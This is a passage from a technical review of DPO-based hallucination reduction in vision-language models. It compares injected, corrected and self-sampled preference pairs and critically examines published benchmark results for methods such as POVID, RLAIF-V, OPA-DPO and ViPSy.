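Yu, Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the model's dominant hallucination stays dominant under off-policy training. Suppose the most probable next token, $h$, is a hallucination. Let $z$ be the token in the training example, $c$ a token that is not a hallucination, and $\Delta_t$ the probability of $h$ minus that of $c$ after $t$ updates. In Remark 4.1, they state that $\Delta_{t+1}\ge\Delta_t\ge 0$ for any $c\neq z$, so the gap never narrows. They apply this at each step to conclude that the hallucination keeps the higher probability.

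The condition $c\neq z$ greatly weakens this result because it excludes the token the model is learning. If the training example contains "cat", the remark applies only to other correct words, such as "kitten", so it does not rule out "cat" overtaking "dog". A model that generates "a grey cat" does not also need to generate "a grey kitten", and by Yu, Xu and colleagues' own definition, one correct token overtaking the hallucination is enough.

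Their proof also contains no rejected answer. It analyses a single step of ordinary supervised training on the token $z$, and it holds whether the model, a person or GPT-4V supplied that token. It therefore cannot explain an advantage of on-policy pairs. In this setting, any such advantage would have to come from the rejected answers.

The proof also appears to contain a sign error. Its intermediate steps imply that the gap between $h$ and $c$ shrinks or stays the same, but in its last line the gap grows. If "kitten" replaces "rabbit" in the illustration, one supervised step of 0.2 on "cat" lowers "dog" from 0.55 to 0.50 and leaves "kitten" at about 0.05, so the gap between them narrows from 0.50 to 0.45. "Dog" does stay ahead of "kitten", as the remark's conclusion requires. The paper's practical case for on-policy data does not depend on the remark, because it rests on an experiment that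 replaces the chosen answers.

### The squeezing effect

Rejected answers that the model would never write can also do damage. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that when training pushes down the probability of one output in a simple softmax classifier, most of that probability goes to whichever output was already the most probable. They call this the squeezing effect, and it becomes stronger as the rejected output becomes less likely.

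The three words after "a grey" also illustrate this. Suppose the update now only lowers the rejected word and does not act on "cat", with a larger step of 1 to make the effect visible.

| | dog | cat | rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Push down "rabbit" | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Push down "dog" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Lowering the probability of "rabbit" makes the model's own error more likely and the correct word slightly less likely, whereas lowering the probability of "dog" shifts most of the freed probability to "cat".

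In a real pair, the push on the chosen word counteracts this squeezing. When both answers share the same opening, it cancels the squeezing completely, which is why "dog" did not gain in the earlier example. Later in the answers, the contexts differ and the push cancels only part of the squeezing. By this reasoning, a lightly edited injected answer should cause less squeezing than a complete answer from another model, even if both contain words the model would never generate.

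Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on text-only models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the rephrased versions they tracked all fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, whereas in supervised fine-tuning that of the chosen answer itself had risen only from −130 to −90. They suggest that this concentration of probability on a few tokens may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

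Yang and colleagues saw similar symptoms in vision-language models. The probability of chosen answers fell during DPO, so they added a loss term to penalise this. Without that term, the share of AMBER descriptions in which the 7B model got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. Removing a different term, which trains the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability when the image is intact than when it is partly masked, raised the share to 15.7%. Squeezing is therefore a plausible cause of the repetition, but probably not the only one.

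Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. Against the standard model, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO, with ChatGPT as the judge. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. This fine-tuning makes both answers more likely, whereas Yang and colleagues' alignment step does so only for the chosen answer. With a model that hallucinates, though, this fine-tuning would teach false descriptions that DPO would then have to remove.

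Sampling achieves the same thing without that extra step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a follow-up to this work, finds that sampled rejected answers are more likely to lie where the model is already confident, which weakens the squeezing, and uses this to explain the advantage of on-policy DPO.

Other researchers explain the effect differently or propose other remedies. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where updates from rejected answers grow fastest, and proposes an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature. *GAW-PO* (2026) assigns each token of the rejected answer its own weight, because DPO weights them all equally, whichever one caused the rejection.

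*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO update into a part from the chosen answer and a part from the rejected answer, and finds that the chosen part does more to move the model towards its final state. The rejected part has a clear influence only later in training, on examples unlike the training data, where it may help the model generalise. If this also holds for vision-language models, a model could learn a fair amount from an injected pair with a good chosen answer, even if the injected error is unrealistic.

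Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the squeezing argument to vision-language models directly. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by

$$w_c=\sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer under the current model, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. The weight approaches zero for answers well below the threshold, so the model largely ignores errors it would never make.

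After supervised training and this modified DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 142.6 on CIDEr for COCO photographs, compared with 136.9 after ordinary DPO and 128.8 before training. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human ones and doesn't count hallucinations. The weight may also miss many injected errors, because it averages log-probability over the whole answer. In a 60-token description where most tokens have a probability of 0.8, changing one word to one with a probability of 0.001 lowers the average log-probability only from −0.22 to −0.33.

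### Overfitting to easy pairs

An unlikely rejected answer also tends to make a pair easy. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO trains too much on pairs whose answers the model can already tell apart. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers come from a weakened view of the image or from a language model that injects errors.

Their estimates of difficulty use two existing models. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, gives one gap between the chosen and rejected answers. LLaVA-1.5 gives another:

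$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,m)$$

A large gap means an easy pair. The LLaVA gap combines the likelihoods of both answers, and it is largest when the reference model assigns a high likelihood to the chosen answer and a low likelihood to the rejected one.

Qiu and colleagues held out a tenth of the pairs and sorted them into four groups by difficulty. DPO's implicit rewards start at zero for every pair, but during training they stayed lower for the hard groups than for the easy ones. This shows that the model learns easy distinctions faster, which is not in itself overfitting. A more worrying result is that after DPO on BPO, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and from 66.1% to 57.8% on SEED-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test.

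Their remedy multiplies $\beta$ by a number between 1 and 2, with the highest values for the easiest pairs. Doubling a pair's $\beta$ doubles its initial gradient, which falls below that of an ordinary pair only after the gap between the two log-ratios reaches about 4.4 nats (at their base value of $\beta=0.2$). The method therefore lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then learn little more from them, rather than simply giving them less weight throughout.

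With this change, GQA accuracy was 59.8% and SEED-Bench accuracy was 64.8%. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% before training to 28.0%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO scores for this model come from weights that BPO's developers released, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Qiu and colleagues ran a more direct test, which gives weaker support. They trained a separate model with ordinary DPO on each quarter of the data. The table shows the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object, which was 54.7% before training.

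| Training pairs | Sorted by CLIP (%) | Sorted by LLaVA-1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter (smallest gap) | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Second quarter | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Third quarter | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Easiest quarter (largest gap) | 52.7 | 46.3 |

Harder pairs clearly worked better when the pairs were sorted by CLIP. There was no steady trend when they were sorted by the reference model's own probabilities, and on AMBER the hardest quarter left the most hallucinations. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest pairs include labelling mistakes, such as a rejected answer that is correct. This is a particular risk with injected errors, because an edit that fails to make the answer false can also make the pair hard to tell apart.

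Dropping the easy pairs did not help consistently either. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% gave Object HalBench rates of 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7%, compared with 43.3% for the full dataset. Even pairs with obvious errors seem to teach the model something, perhaps because their chosen answers are still good examples.

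## Published benchmark scores and how far they can be compared

If a model learns little from errors it would never make, training on injected pairs should leave more hallucinations than training on pairs built from the model's own errors. Published scores show a large gap in that direction. Nam and Jeong compared ViPSy with earlier methods, all on LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the table, the response rate is the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, and the last three columns are AMBER scores. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

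| Method | Type of pair | Response rate | CHAIR | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) | | 51.3 | 7.9 | 36.8 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Sampled | 52.6 | 9.8 | 46.4 | 5.4 |
| HALVA | Injected | 41.3 | 6.8 | 33.3 | 3.5 |
| HA-DPO | Corrected | 39.0 | 6.6 | 30.9 | 3.2 |
| POVID | Injected, plus noisy-image answers | 31.6 | 5.4 | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| TPR | Reassembled from samples | 11.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
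| RLAIF-V | Sampled | 8.6 | 2.9 | 15.8 | 0.9 |
| OPA-DPO | Corrected | 8.6 | 2.7 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| SENTINEL | Sampled | 5.3 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| ViPSy | Sampled | 4.0 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

POVID lowered the response-level hallucination rate by 38%, and RLAIF-V lowered it by 83%. HALVA's rate was 41.3%, slightly below the 42.0% of OPERA, which involves no preference training and changes only how the model picks its tokens. On AMBER's Hal score, OPERA (27.7%) did slightly better than POVID.

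Differences among the best methods are much less certain. Nam and Jeong report that ViPSy reduced the response rate by 24.5% compared with SENTINEL, but on 300 images that is a difference of only about four descriptions. The evidence from AMBER is firmer because the gap in Hal is about 40 descriptions across 1,004 images.

### Sorting the methods by who wrote the answers

The second column of the table differs in places from Nam and Jeong's grouping, which divides methods into "intervention-based" and "sampling-based". They count TPR as the strongest intervention-based method, but they describe it as replacing topics in an answer with alternatives resampled from a vision-language model. For the cat photograph, it might take "a grey cat" from one sample and "on a table beside a bowl" from another. If the resampled text comes from the model being trained, the pair is much closer to a sampled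 pair than to an injected one, and TPR's 11.0% is weak evidence about errors that an outside editor writes.

Nam and Jeong classify OPA-DPO as a sampling method, although GPT-4V wrote many of its chosen answers by correcting the model's own. The rest come from RLAIF-V's dataset, where Yang and colleagues got their 4,800 examples and used the preferred answers as ground truth. OPA-DPO therefore also benefits from RLAIF-V's sampling and checking.

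LLaVA-RLHF is the clearest sign that sampling alone is not enough. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on human feedback and then used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, yet LLaVA-RLHF hallucinates slightly more than the untrained model.

Results for the 13B LLaVA-1.5 also do not clearly separate the types of method. HSA-DPO, which detects hallucinated sentences and rewrites them, lowered the response-level hallucination rate from 44.6% to 5.0%, placing a correction method between SENTINEL (3.3%) and OPA-DPO (6.0%). HALVA's rate was 47.3%, higher than before training. The methods that inject errors with an outside model perform poorly in both comparisons, but there are only two, both from 2024, and only HALVA appears in the 13B results.

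### Three different scores for POVID

POVID's response rate depends heavily on who measured it. The three papers below all tested the 7B model on Object HalBench.

| Method | Yang and colleagues (%) | Yu, Xu and colleagues (%) | Nam and Jeong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) | 55.67 | 55.00 | 51.3 |
| HA-DPO | 54.00 | 53.33 | 39.0 |
| POVID | 50.67 | 36.67 | 31.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.00 | 14.67 | 8.6 |
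| OPA-DPO | 13.00 | 14.00 | 8.6 |

POVID removed 9% of the hallucinated descriptions by the first set of figures, 33% by the second, and 38% by the third. Readers would conclude from the first paper that injected pairs barely work, but from either of the others that they work moderately well.

Differences in test procedure probably explain little of the gap between 50.67% and 36.67%, because the untrained model scored almost the same in both papers. A difference in answer length is also an unlikely cause, because much shorter descriptions should mention far fewer real objects, and POVID's AMBER coverage was 51.3% in the first paper and 50.1% in the second.

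Yang and colleagues retested the official POVID weights, always taking the most probable token. The model scored almost the same as LLaVA-1.5 without preference training, with a Hal score of 34.3% against 34.7% and a POPE accuracy of 84.77% against 84.93%. Yu, Xu and colleagues measured a Hal score of 28.6% for POVID, close to Nam and Jeong's 28.7%. Yang and colleagues may have tested a different version of the weights, or the weights may not have loaded properly, but this is a guess. Yu, Xu and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

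The remaining gap, between 36.67% and 31.6%, is easier to attribute to the procedure, because Nam and Jeong's scores are lower for every method in the table, including the untrained model. However, HA-DPO's score fell by 14 points, and the procedure can't fully explain that drop.

The object-level rates are even harder to compare. For the untrained 7B model, the share of mentioned objects that are false is 15.96% in Yang and colleagues' results and 25.9% in Nam and Jeong's, even though Nam and Jeong found fewer descriptions with errors. The two groups must be counting mentions differently. In Nam and Jeong's 13B results, the rates for HALVA (12.8%) and LLaVA-RLHF (11.8%) match Yang and colleagues' figures, but the rate for the untrained model does not. If those two rates were counted Yang and colleagues' way, they make both methods look far better than they are. Yu, Xu and colleagues also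 seem to have swapped the object-level rates of POVID and HA-DPO, because they give POVID the higher rate (15.43% against 9.58%) although far fewer of its descriptions contain an error.

The three papers are also not fully independent. The first two report identical values for all four AMBER scores of the untrained model, LLaVA-RLHF, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V. Yu, Xu and colleagues either copied these scores or reran the same weights with deterministic decoding.

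POVID trails RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO by at least 22 points in every paper, and no choice among the published figures closes that gap. The order of RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO is less clear, because they are three points apart in one paper, less than one point apart in another, and tied in the third.

### Other differences between the methods

The origin of the answers is only one of many things that vary from method to method.

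| Method | Training data | Outside help | Rounds | Change to ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALVA | 21,500 examples | Gemini writes the correct answers | 1 | Replaces DPO with a loss on phrases |
| POVID | 17,000 examples | GPT-4V writes the errors | 1, in two stages | Adds answers from noisy images |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 prompts | LLaVA-NeXT 34B judges | 4 | None |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 examples | GPT-4V corrects | 1 | Supervised fine-tuning first, then extra loss terms |
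| SENTINEL | 8,600 pairs | Two object detectors judge | 1 | Compares single sentences |
| ViPSy | 7,000 pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges | 1 | None |

Data volume can't explain the poor results of injection, since HALVA and POVID used the most examples. Other differences between the methods may. RLAIF-V collects new pairs from the updated model three times, which gives it a chance to correct remaining errors. ViPSy relies on a judge that did not exist when Zhou and colleagues built POVID. Its developers also trained the image encoder along with the language model, as did Yang and colleagues, whereas Yu, Xu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen. Some of ViPSy's gain may therefore come from a better image encoder.

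OPA-DPO shows that the response rate can fall substantially without preference pairs. Its initial supervised step, which trains the model only on corrected and ground-truth answers, lowered the rate from 55.67% to 28.00%. That is lower than any of the three published rates for POVID.

The extra terms in its loss, one for attention to the image and one that keeps the chosen answer probable, also matter. Yang and colleagues also weight each sentence by how badly it hallucinates and by whether the model misread the image. All of these choices are independent of whether the pairs are on-policy.

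Later researchers also had an advantage because they could choose settings that do well on Object HalBench and AMBER, which were already the standard tests when they designed their methods.

### What the models leave out

A model can avoid mentioning false objects by mentioning fewer objects. Nam and Jeong's main comparison leaves out AMBER's coverage score, which would reveal this, but the other two papers include it. The table gives the figures for the 7B model from Yang and colleagues, except for the last two rows, which come from Yu, Xu and colleagues.

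| Model or method | CHAIR (%) | Coverage (%) | Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) | 7.7 | 51.6 | 34.7 |
| HALVA | 6.6 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0 | 50.4 | 16.2 |
| OPA-DPO, supervised step only | 5.6 | 52.8 | 23.2 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.2 | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 48.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 |

A drop in coverage from 51.6% to 47.9% sounds small, but hallucinated objects are rare to begin with. Suppose the untrained model's descriptions mention 100 real objects. With a CHAIR score of 7.7%, they also contain about eight false ones. After OPA-DPO, similar descriptions would mention about 93 real objects and two false ones, so the model has dropped seven real objects to get rid of six false ones. RLAIF-V makes a better trade, losing about two real objects and five false ones. HALVA removes only one false object but adds nearly three real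 ones. (These are rough figures, because AMBER averages both scores over descriptions.)

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model has become somewhat conservative, and say the details it omits are often not central to the image. But in one of their own examples, the photograph shows a young man sitting on concrete steps and looking at his phone, and the trained 13B model mentions the steps, the graffiti, the sweatshirt, the backpack and the parking lot, but not the phone.

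The model also answers POPE's yes-or-no questions more cautiously after OPA-DPO. On the adversarial questions, precision rose from 89.10% to 95.61%, while accuracy fell from 84.93% to 82.60%. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so both error rates can be calculated from these figures. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly confirms fell from about 10% to 3%, while the share of present objects that it denies rose from 20% to 32%.

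Yang and colleagues could have reported lower hallucination rates by accepting a worse model. When they gave the image term in their loss five times its usual weight, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 13.00% to 9.67%. But coverage fell to 43.5%, a fifth of the AMBER descriptions contained repetition loops, and the MMHal-Bench score dropped from 2.83 to 2.26.

GPT-4V, by contrast, hallucinates in 30.7% of its AMBER descriptions, almost as many as the untrained LLaVA-1.5, but it mentions two thirds of the objects in each image, compared with half for LLaVA-1.5. A longer description has more chances to contain an error, and Hal counts a description with one false object out of twenty the same as one with five out of six. Coverage therefore matters when assessing Yu, Xu and colleagues' claim that their 13B model surpasses GPT-4V. Their model hallucinates in fewer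 responses on Object HalBench, 11.33% compared with 13.6%, but its coverage is only 47.9%, and it scores lower on MMHal-Bench, 3.36 compared with 3.49.

### Losses on other visual tasks

Nam and Jeong also tested the models on tasks that don't involve describing a photograph. HallusionBench has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions. CV-Bench tests counting, spatial relations, depth order and relative distance. MMVP has questions about pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, encodes almost identically. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the questions about both images correctly. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

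| Method | HallusionBench (%) | CV-Bench (%) | MMVP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) | 46.8 | 61.9 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 41.8 | 27.8 | 12.0 |
| HALVA | 48.8 | 61.3 | 23.3 |
| POVID | 46.5 | 62.6 | 25.3 |
| TPR | 39.8 | 63.6 | 29.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1 | 42.4 | 24.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9 | 59.5 | 28.0 |
| SENTINEL | 47.6 | 61.9 | 24.6 |
| ViPSy | 48.1 | 64.4 | 30.6 |

RLAIF-V lost nearly 12 points on HallusionBench and almost 20 on CV-Bench, while POVID stayed close to the untrained model on both. Injection therefore has an advantage over RLAIF-V here, but not over sampling in general, because SENTINEL and ViPSy also sample and lost nothing. HALVA has the highest HallusionBench score, although it is one of the weakest methods at reducing false objects in descriptions.

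RLAIF-V's loss on CV-Bench may partly reflect the format of its answers. On the broader MMBench, Yu, Xu and colleagues found that it lost only 1.5 points, from 64.37% to 62.84%. POVID scored 64.46%. A model that had lost much of its visual ability should have scored lower than RLAIF-V did. Four rounds of training on free-form answers may have made the model less reliable at the short answers that CV-Bench expects, but neither paper checks this.

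A total score can also stay nearly the same while its component scores move in opposite directions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RLAIF-V scored 83.5 on LLaVA-Bench, close to the untrained model's 83.0. Its score for detailed descriptions rose from 74.4 to 83.7, while its score for conversation fell from 84.1 to 75.8. LLaVA-RLHF had the highest total, 88.9, even though it hallucinated the most.

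### Training on what the benchmarks count

SENTINEL's training signal closely resembles the metrics used to evaluate it. Both the signal and Object HalBench check only whether the objects mentioned are in the photograph, so neither penalises a wrong relation. ViPSy's cue also focuses on objects.

SENTINEL's training data reward exactly what Object HalBench and AMBER count, so low scores on these benchmarks are weaker evidence of general faithfulness than they would otherwise be. This doesn't mean that SENTINEL has learned the answers to the test. Its detectors accept any object name, whereas Object HalBench is limited to 80 kinds of object, and SENTINEL also does well on AMBER, which has its own images and a longer list of objects.

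Scores on the other tasks suggest that the improvement is narrow. SENTINEL removed about 90% of the hallucinated descriptions on Object HalBench, yet its CV-Bench score was the same as the untrained model's, and its HallusionBench and MMVP scores rose by only about one point. ViPSy improved by seven points on MMVP and 2.5 on CV-Bench, so its benefit extends somewhat beyond naming objects. Nam and Jeong note that they have not explored complex reasoning and spatial understanding in depth.

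RLAIF-V's judge checks a wider range of claims, including colours and positions, so RLAIF-V might do better on a benchmark that counts errors of every kind. MMHal-Bench is the closest to such a benchmark. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RLAIF-V beat OPA-DPO on MMHal-Bench, 3.00 to 2.83, but OPA-DPO did better on both AMBER and Object HalBench.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple found problems with two of these tests. MMHal-Bench's judge isn't given the image and relies on a human-written answer. If a model correctly mentions a scratch on the cat's bowl and the human-written answer doesn't, the judge may treat the scratch as a hallucination and mark the reply down. Penalising such correct details favours models that say little.

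The judge's scores also vary between papers. Yang and colleagues measured 2.01 for the untrained 7B model and 2.08 for POVID, but Zhou and colleagues had reported 2.42 for the untrained model. Comparing that 2.42 with the 2.08 would make it appear that POVID worsens the model. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so each reply changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 POPE questions on which a model's answer had been marked wrong, and found that the label was wrong or open to dispute in up to 20% of them. The untrained LLaVA-1.5 gets about 15% of the adversarial questions wrong by the official labels. If a similar share of these errors came from faulty labels, they would affect about three percentage points of its accuracy, which is about as large as the gap between the untrained model and OPA-DPO or RLAIF-V. Bad labels affect every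 model, so their effect partly cancels out in a comparison, but a difference of one or two points on POPE still means little.

### Smaller gains on newer models

Most of these comparisons use LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Nam and Jeong also made new ViPSy pairs for four models from 2024 and 2025 and trained each model on its own pairs. Each cell in the table gives the rate before and after training. The average covers five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER.

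| Model | Average (%) | Object HalBench, response rate (%) | AMBER, Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 25.24 → 3.72 | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 → 8.16 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 26.4 → 23.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 → 5.84 | 11.6 → 9.6 | 8.3 → 7.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 → 6.78 | 8.3 → 7.3 | 24.6 → 17.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 → 8.70 | 5.6 → 5.0 | 38.8 → 29.4 |

ViPSy lowered the average by 85% for LLaVA-1.5 but by only 12% to 25% for the newer models. On Object HalBench, the improvement for each newer model is two to six descriptions out of 300.

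Part of the reason is that newer models hallucinate less on Object HalBench to begin with. But they still had room to improve on AMBER, where Kimi-VL started with a higher Hal score than LLaVA-1.5 and ended at 29.4%, three times LLaVA-1.5's final score. ViPSy may suit LLaVA-1.5 better, or its judge may be less useful to a model whose visual perception is already nearly as good as the judge's.

After training, LLaVA-1.5 has a lower response rate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and less than half its Hal score. It is still a much weaker model, scoring 35.4% on MMStar, a test of visual understanding and reasoning, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 61.7%. Answer length probably explains some of the difference in hallucination. Before training, mPLUG-Owl3 and Kimi-VL had similar CHAIR scores, 5.4% and 5.9%, so about the same share of the objects they named were false. But their Hal scores were 8.3% and 38.8%, most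 likely because Kimi-VL names many more objects in each description.

Sampling also produces fewer hallucinations to train against as models improve. If each sample independently had a 9% chance of containing a hallucinated object, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Object HalBench descriptions, all eight samples for a photograph would be free of them 47% of the time. The actual share should be higher, because errors cluster in difficult photographs. ViPSy's judge still has to pick a worst answer in these cases, and it may differ from the best one only in minor details. Injection can supply an error for every photograph, so it could become relatively more useful for models that rarely hallucinate.

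Nam and Jeong did not test this, since they trained the newer models only on ViPSy's pairs. The closest results for injection come from other groups, which used other measures. In Amirloo and colleagues' tests, training on POVID's GPT-4V pairs modestly improved LLaVA-1.6's score on MMHal-Bench. APASI, where the model writes the errors itself, nearly halved the share of Qwen2-VL's descriptions with a hallucinated object.

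## Experiments that change only how the pairs are made

The published methods differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether injected or sampled pairs work better. Training one model several times and changing only the pairs gives a cleaner comparison. Amirloo and colleagues did this in 2024, and injection beat sampling on their hallucination benchmarks. More recent experiments seem to favour the model's own answers, but they don't test injection directly.

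Injected and sampled pairs differ in both the preferred and the rejected response, so an experiment that swaps whole pairs can't show which response caused a difference in results. An experiment that swaps only one response can isolate that response's effect, but it tests only part of the difference between injection and sampling.

The table lists what each experiment varied. Higher scores are better on MMHal-Bench, and lower scores are better on the other measures. For MMHal-Bench, Amirloo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the image.

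| Experiment | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amirloo and colleagues, POVID prompts | Dataset's or model's own | Injected or model's own | MMHal-Bench: 3.07 injected, 2.94 own |
| Amirloo and colleagues, VLFeedback | Same | Injected or from other models | MMHal-Bench: 3.33 injected, 3.00 other models |
| Amirloo and colleagues, masked view | Same | Injected or model's own guesses | MMHal-Bench: 2.93 injected, 2.71 or 2.99 guesses |
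| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Dataset's or model's own | Same | Object HalBench, response level: 24.33% dataset, 13.67% own |
| Yang and colleagues | Same | Same (only the reference model differs) | AMBER, Hal: 22.6% without earlier fine-tuning, 11.6% with it |
| Nam and Jeong | Model's own, with or without a visual cue | Model's own, with or without a visual cue | Average of five rates: 7.14% without the cue, 3.72% with it |

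### Injected pairs against ranked samples

Amirloo and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.6 7B and used the 17,000 images and questions in POVID. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on POVID's injected pairs. For another copy, they kept the images and questions but sampled two answers to each question from the model as it trained, and LLaVA-1.6 34B picked the better one. They call this online DPO.

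A third copy trained on a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\tilde y_w,\tilde y_l)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the answers in the existing pair, and $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ are the newly sampled ones. The value of $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each example uses one pair or the other.

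Amirloo and colleagues repeated all three runs with RLHF-V, which pairs answers from Muffin and other models with human corrections. LLaVA-1.6 therefore generated neither answer in those pairs. MM-Vet, in the last column of the table, tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | Coverage (%) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
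| None (LLaVA-1.6, 7B) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 68.13 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| POVID, injected pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 73.48 | 78.63 | 40.60 |
| POVID, own samples | 86.49 | 2.94 | 68.45 | 82.61 | 43.26 |
| POVID, mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 74.53 | 82.75 | 42.80 |
| RLHF-V, corrected pairs | 83.86 | 3.26 | 64.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |
| RLHF-V, own samples | 85.40 | 3.27 | 68.13 | 79.66 | 41.01 |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 67.82 | 78.46 | 41.10 |

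On POVID's prompts, training on injected pairs gave better scores on POPE, MMHal-Bench and coverage than training on the model's own samples, but worse scores on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. Amirloo and colleagues find this intuitive, because Zhou and colleagues designed POVID's pairs specifically to reduce hallucination, while two samples from the same model may hallucinate about equally.

Several of these gaps are small. If scores on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions vary by about two points around their average, the average is uncertain by about 0.2, more than the 0.13 separating injected from sampled pairs. The LLaVA-Bench scores are also noisy, and the paper gives both 80.85 and 78.96 for the same untrained model. The gap on POPE, a test with many disputed labels, is 1.6 points. Amirloo and colleagues also searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$, and reported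 the best result for each method, so some of the differences may come from the search.

The difference in coverage looks firmer. Training on injected pairs raised the share of labelled objects the model mentioned by about five percentage points, while training on the model's own samples hardly changed it. But Amirloo and colleagues left out CHAIR because they found it noisy and not always consistent with model quality, so their results do not show how many false objects were mentioned along with the additional true ones.

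The RLHF-V results show the opposite. The model's own samples beat the corrected pairs by nine points on LLaVA-Bench and by about four on coverage and MM-Vet, and tied with them on MMHal-Bench. Training on the corrected pairs made the model worse on everything except MMHal-Bench.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the kind of pair. When the model trained on its own samples, it scored 2.94 on MMHal-Bench with POVID's prompts and 3.27 with RLHF-V's. That gap is more than twice the one between injected and sampled pairs. LLaVA-1.6 had already trained on the dialogues that POVID uses, so two samples for the same question may have been nearly identical, which would make them hard for the judge to rank.

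On POVID's prompts, mixing came close to the better of the two methods, or slightly beat it, on every measure except MM-Vet. It gave no clear benefit on RLHF-V's prompts, where the corrected pairs added little. The case for mixing also depends on the judge. On the original version of MMHal-Bench, whose judge doesn't receive the image, the model scores 2.95 before preference training, 3.16 after training on injected pairs, 2.88 on its own samples and 2.83 on the mixture.

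### How much the judge limited the samples

The judge, LLaVA-1.6 34B, probably made the sampled pairs less effective. RLAIF-V used the same model as a judge, under the name LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and there it was reliable at checking small claims but poor at grading whole answers. Amirloo and colleagues had it compare two answers side by side, which may be easier than grading them separately, but it still had to assess whole answers.

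They did check their judge on pairs from existing datasets. It picked the chosen answer in 98.55% of held-out POVID pairs, 93.90% of RLHF-V pairs and 90.91% of VLFeedback pairs. These figures probably overstate its accuracy during training, when it compares two samples from the same model. Those samples may share most of their mistakes and differ only in a detail, whereas a POVID pair contains an error that GPT-4V added on purpose.

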